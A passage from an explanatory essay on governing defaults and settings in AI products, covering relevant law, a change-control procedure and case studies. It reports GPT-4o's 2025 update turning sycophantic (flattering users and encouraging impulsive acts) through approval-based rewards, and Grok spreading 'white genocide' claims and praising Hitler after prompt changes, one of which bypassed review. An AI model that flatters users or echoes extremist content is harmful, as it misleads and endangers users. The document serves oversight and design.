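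A single click makes a default easiest to change, but people can click by mistake or without understanding what will happen. Ayres therefore suggests rules that make them think, require clear wording, or train and test them first. Lawmakers can also deliberately make a default hard to leave when a bad choice would hurt others, but not enough to justify a ban. Ayres calls this a *sticky default*. The table applies these ideas to AI products.

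| Who a bad choice would hurt | How to change the default | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone | One click | A chatbot's tone |
| The user, seriously | Show that the user understands the result | Letting an agent delete the user's own files |
| Other people, slightly | Extra steps and a stated reason | Letting an agent rebook shared rooms |
| Other people, severely | No change allowed | Switching off emergency braking for pedestrians |

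Altering rules can also differ between people. A Thai restaurant Ayres goes to seems to require more convincing from non-Asian customers before it serves them very spicy food. Anthropic similarly verifies security firms before giving them access to Claude Mythos. Such rules save trusted people effort but can treat others unfairly if the provider judges them by a poor proxy.

Extra steps don't always protect users. When Mirza and colleagues tried to change Facebook's default on sharing data from other apps and websites, they needed five steps to reach the setting and then had to confirm their identity. The identity check has a security purpose, but the long route mainly keeps people in a default that benefits Meta. A provider should make a more protective setting at least as easy to choose as a less protective one.

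### What the law requires in late 2026

European law already regulates some defaults, mainly those that affect personal data and the ranking of content.

| Law | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25 | By default, process only the personal data needed for each purpose, and don't make it public unless the person chooses to | May 2018 |
| UK children's code | Give children high-privacy settings by default unless there is a compelling reason not to | September 2021 |
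| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters and why some matter more than others | February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large platforms must offer a version of each ranking that doesn't use profiling | August 2023 for the first platforms |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Manage risks, document design choices and provide for human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |

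Article 27 requires reasons as well as a list of parameters, so a platform that publishes the list alone hasn't fully complied. Article 38 requires an option without profiling but doesn't make it the default, so users who never open the settings will still get a feed based on profiling.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come closest to a general rule about settings. They will cover many systems used for hiring, policing and public benefits. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to document their main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system optimizes. This documentation overlaps with a decision record, but it doesn't have to state how many errors of one kind the provider would accept to avoid one error of another kind.

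According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, a European office with a harmful 14-day deadline may be breaking other laws, but it doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

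### Have these laws changed anything?

In 2021, the year platforms had to comply with the UK children's code, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16. The same year, YouTube made uploads by 13- to 17-year-olds private by default and turned off autoplay for them. Both companies were also under political pressure elsewhere, so the code may not have been the only reason for these changes.

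Enforcement of GDPR's Article 25 has been slower. In 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly for making children's accounts public by default in 2020. Mirza and colleagues note that the fine was also for nudging users toward less private settings. TikTok had already made the accounts of users under 16 private in January 2021. The fine may deter other companies, but it came too late to protect the children whose accounts had been public.

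Companies can also offer an option but make it hard to keep. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. Mirza and colleagues cite Canada's privacy commissioner, who found that 97 percent of websites and apps used deceptive designs that undermined privacy.

The clearest evidence that changing a default changes behavior comes from Apple's 2021 rule requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Only 4 percent of US users and 12 percent worldwide agreed, according to early figures reported by Mirza and colleagues. Later measurements were higher, but tracking still fell. Apple's own advertising business also gained an advantage over its rivals, and competition authorities in several countries opened investigations.

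This evidence is about settings and choices, and it doesn't show whether children or other users were harmed less. A law could improve every default it covers and still leave people worse off if companies move the same practices to settings it doesn't cover.

### How a ChatGPT update came to flatter users

The law rarely specifies how a company should test a change to a default, so companies' own procedures matter. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

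OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release gave mixed results:

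- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor test for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new training reward. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well in such a trial. OpenAI overruled the experts who had doubts, although they were the most independent check on the update.

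The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the new version for about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

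OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

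OpenAI also acknowledged that one default couldn't suit so many people, and promised a choice of personalities. That may help with tone, but a user who wants constant agreement could choose the personality that does them the most harm. Every option therefore still needs to meet a minimum standard of honesty.

### How Grok's instructions went wrong twice

OpenAI's update went through its usual checks, but someone at xAI bypassed that company's. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something unrelated. In an explanation reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization and circumvented the usual review, but it didn't name the person.

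xAI restored the earlier prompt. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts, promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt for an incident in February too, according to The Decoder (2025), so whatever it did after the first incident hadn't prevented a second.

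The next failure came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other software that fed into Grok added old instructions to its prompt. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. Grok then repeated the extremist views it found in people's posts.

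xAI said it normally tested Grok together with its system prompt before releasing changes, but it didn't explain why those tests missed the old instructions. The publication of the prompt probably didn't help either, because the instructions came from a separate piece of code. xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8 but didn't disable Grok's replies on X until 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. The monitoring team announced in May should have been able to act sooner.

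xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and running experiments to see which ones mattered. It then deleted the old instructions, tested Grok again on simulations of the posts that had triggered the behavior, and added monitoring and checks before release. Some damage remained after the fix. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's later explanation that Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, so xAI had to change the prompt again.

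The old instructions may not fully explain the failure. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that a few days earlier, xAI had deliberately told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Stricter controls on unauthorized changes can't prevent harm from a change the company has approved.

Publishing the prompts did help outsiders study such changes. According to The Decoder, The New York Times ran 41 political questions through Grok with the prompts xAI had used at different times. Grok avoided saying whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but answered the question when given the July prompt.

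### A procedure for changing settings

Change control starts by sorting settings according to the harm a bad value could do. The housing-benefit office could sort its chatbot's settings like this:

| Possible harm | Example | Who approves a change | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond cost or speed | Messages per batch | An engineer, after a colleague's check | At once |
| Minor and easy to reverse | Number of reminders | The setting's owner | For a tenth of claimants, then everyone |
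| Severe or hard to reverse | Days allowed for a reply | The head of the office, after hearing from a tenants' adviser | In several stages, with staff checking each closure |

Suppose the supplier offers a new version of the chatbot that words its questions differently. The deadline would stay the same, but claimants might misunderstand the new questions and fail to reply. The office should therefore treat the update as a change to a high-harm setting and take these steps:

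1. The head of the office decides whether to go ahead, and can refuse even if the test results look good.
2. Staff run the new version on old claims with all the other live settings in place. This could reveal a problem like the one in Waymo's 2025 release, which made a sensible rule dangerous beside school buses.
3. The office tells claimants and local advice centers what will change, when, and how to report a problem.
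4. The first stage covers 125 claimants. Whenever the chatbot would close a case, a member of staff phones the claimant before any payment stops.
5. The office decides in advance what number of wrongful closures will make it return to the old version. Anyone on duty can do this without waiting for a meeting.
6. If the new version has harmed anyone, the office reopens their cases and pays what it owes them.
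7. The head of the office reviews the new version after six months, or earlier if the supplier changes it again.

The office has to calculate the number of wrongful closures that triggers a reversal in the fifth step. About 100 of the 125 claimants will be entitled to the benefit. The chatbot now wrongly cuts off 12 percent of entitled claimants, so the office should expect about 12 wrongful closures even if the new version is no worse. If the office sets the trigger at 20, the chance of a needless reversal is only about 1.5 percent.

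A trigger of 20 would catch a doubling of the error rate about 85 percent of the time, but it would catch a rise from 12 to 16 percent only about 17 percent of the time. The office can make the test more sensitive by including more people in the next stage before it lets the chatbot close cases alone.

It also needs a separate figure for each group. If the error rate among app users doubled from 6 to 12 percent, the expected total would rise only from 12 to about 16 or 17, because the other 25 entitled claimants use the post. The total would probably stay below 20, so the office would miss the problem.

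### Treating settings like code

The car industry has a more formal method for some of these checks. Its electronics standard, ISO 26262, covers two kinds of values that change how software behaves. *Configuration data* controls how engineers build the software, such as whether they include a function for a particular car model. Engineers apply *calibration data*, such as a car's idle speed or a braking limit, after the software is built.

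A wrong value can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code, so the standard requires engineers to specify and verify both kinds of data. For calibration data, the specification must state each value's purpose, valid range, units and known dependencies on other values. The data must meet safety requirements that match those of the software that uses it. The standard also calls for protection against unintended changes, such as automatic plausibility checks or a second stored copy for comparison.

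A chatbot company could apply the same idea to system prompts. Before each release and periodically afterwards, a program would compare the full text that reaches the model with the text the owner approved. In July 2025, such a check could have found the instructions that xAI's other software had added, even though nobody had edited the main prompt.

This kind of verification shows that a value matches its specification, but not that the specification is fair. If a manufacturer specifies a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ and the car has that limit, it passes. Someone still has to decide whether the limit gives pedestrians enough protection, and put the reasons in a decision record.

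### Would reviewing settings stop all work?

Sorting settings by how much harm they could do greatly reduces the work of reviewing them. Without sorting, engineers can reasonably object that a product has hundreds of settings and a committee can't discuss each one. Suppose a product has 400 settings, of which 350 can do no real harm, 40 can do minor harm and 10 can do severe harm. If the committee skips the harmless settings, spends two hours on each of the 40 and 20 hours on each of the 10, the first full review takes 280 hours. Spending 20 hours on every setting would take 8,000.

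The sorting will contain mistakes, as it did in the insurance study, where a routine-looking data split mattered most. Each year, the team could fully review ten randomly chosen settings from the harmless group. If several are risky, it should sort the whole group again.

Large updates are also less frequent than the objection implies. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so an extra week of expert testing for each would have totaled five weeks, some of which could have run alongside other work.

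But delaying a change that would protect people can do harm. If the benefit office questions 1,000 claimants a month, extending the deadline from 14 to 28 days would prevent 56 wrongful closures a month. If a committee took three months to approve the extension, 168 people would be left without their rent money. The office should be able to make a protective change quickly, monitor the extra cost, and complete the review afterwards.

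Urgent changes also need a fast approval route. OpenAI was right to change ChatGPT's system prompt on a Sunday night instead of waiting for a full review. But people can misuse this route to avoid scrutiny, so it should only let them restore an approved value or add a temporary restriction. A second person should confirm the change, and a restriction should expire after a few days unless the setting's owner approves it.
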